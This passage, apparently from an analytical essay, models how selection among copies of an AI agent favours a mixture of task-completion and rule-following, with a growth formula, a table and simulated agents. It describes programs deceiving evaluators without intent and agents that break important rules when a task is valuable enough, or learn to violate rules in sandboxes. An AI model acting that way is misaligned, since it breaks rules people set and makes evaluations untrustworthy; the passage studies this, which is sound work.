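The programs in this model do not communicate or adjust their designs to what people do, and Harris avoids attributing intentions to them. His result is therefore about which behaviour spreads. A program could deceive evaluators without intending to, as an orchid deceives the insects that pollinate it.

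Brennan and colleagues apply the earlier model of Brennan and Lo, in which shared luck favours a mixture of behaviours, to copies of an AI agent. In each generation, all the copies face the same choice between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. Either action may turn out to be the one that the environment rewards, and the outcome is the same for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces *m* new copies, and the others produce none. If the environment rewards the task with probability *p*, and a share *f* of the copies choose the task, the long-run growth rate is:

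log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. The table shows what happens when the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and each successful copy produces two more.

| Share of copies that choose the task | Chance that a given copy is rewarded | Typical growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.05 |
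| 100% | 80% | None: the line dies out |

A line in which every copy chooses the task lasts only five generations on average. Yet selection favours this line in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only the task. Success in a sandbox therefore does not reliably predict how well a line will do where conduct also matters.

Giving the agent a second goal does not necessarily solve the problem, because an agent that weighs the task against the rule can break any rule for a sufficiently valuable task. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that gives fixed weights to the value of the task and the importance of the rule, and is more likely to choose the task when its weighted value is higher. They fitted the weights to a simulated environment in which people never reward breaking an important rule. When the rule's importance is 2.5, the best-fitting agent breaks it about 0.5% of the time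 if the task is worth 1, 29% if it is worth 3, and 97% if it is worth 5.

A third agent learns separately for each situation. It counts how often the environment has rewarded the task there, and chooses the task with roughly that frequency. If it starts with no preference and meets a situation 139 times without the task ever being rewarded, it will choose the task 0.7% of the time. If it then enters a sandbox, it will choose the task nearly 10% of the time after 14 more encounters with the same situation, and half the time after 139. The agent is therefore slow to completely reverse what it learned from people, but violations become common much sooner.

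As in Brennan and Lo's original model, the advantage of a mixture depends on all copies facing the same outcome. If they did so in only half of all generations, the best proportion of copies choosing the task would rise from 80% to 88%. The model also assumes that a copy that chooses wrongly leaves no successors, whereas a company might keep a system that had made a mistake.

The copies in the model don't have to know any of this, because selection acts only on what they do. A copy that tried to infer its purpose could easily get it wrong. In a sandbox, it would conclude that only the task mattered. In the mixed environment, it would see that the environment rewarded the task four times in five, and might conclude that it was meant to choose the task every time. If all the copies acted on that conclusion, none would leave successors the first time the environment rewarded conduct.
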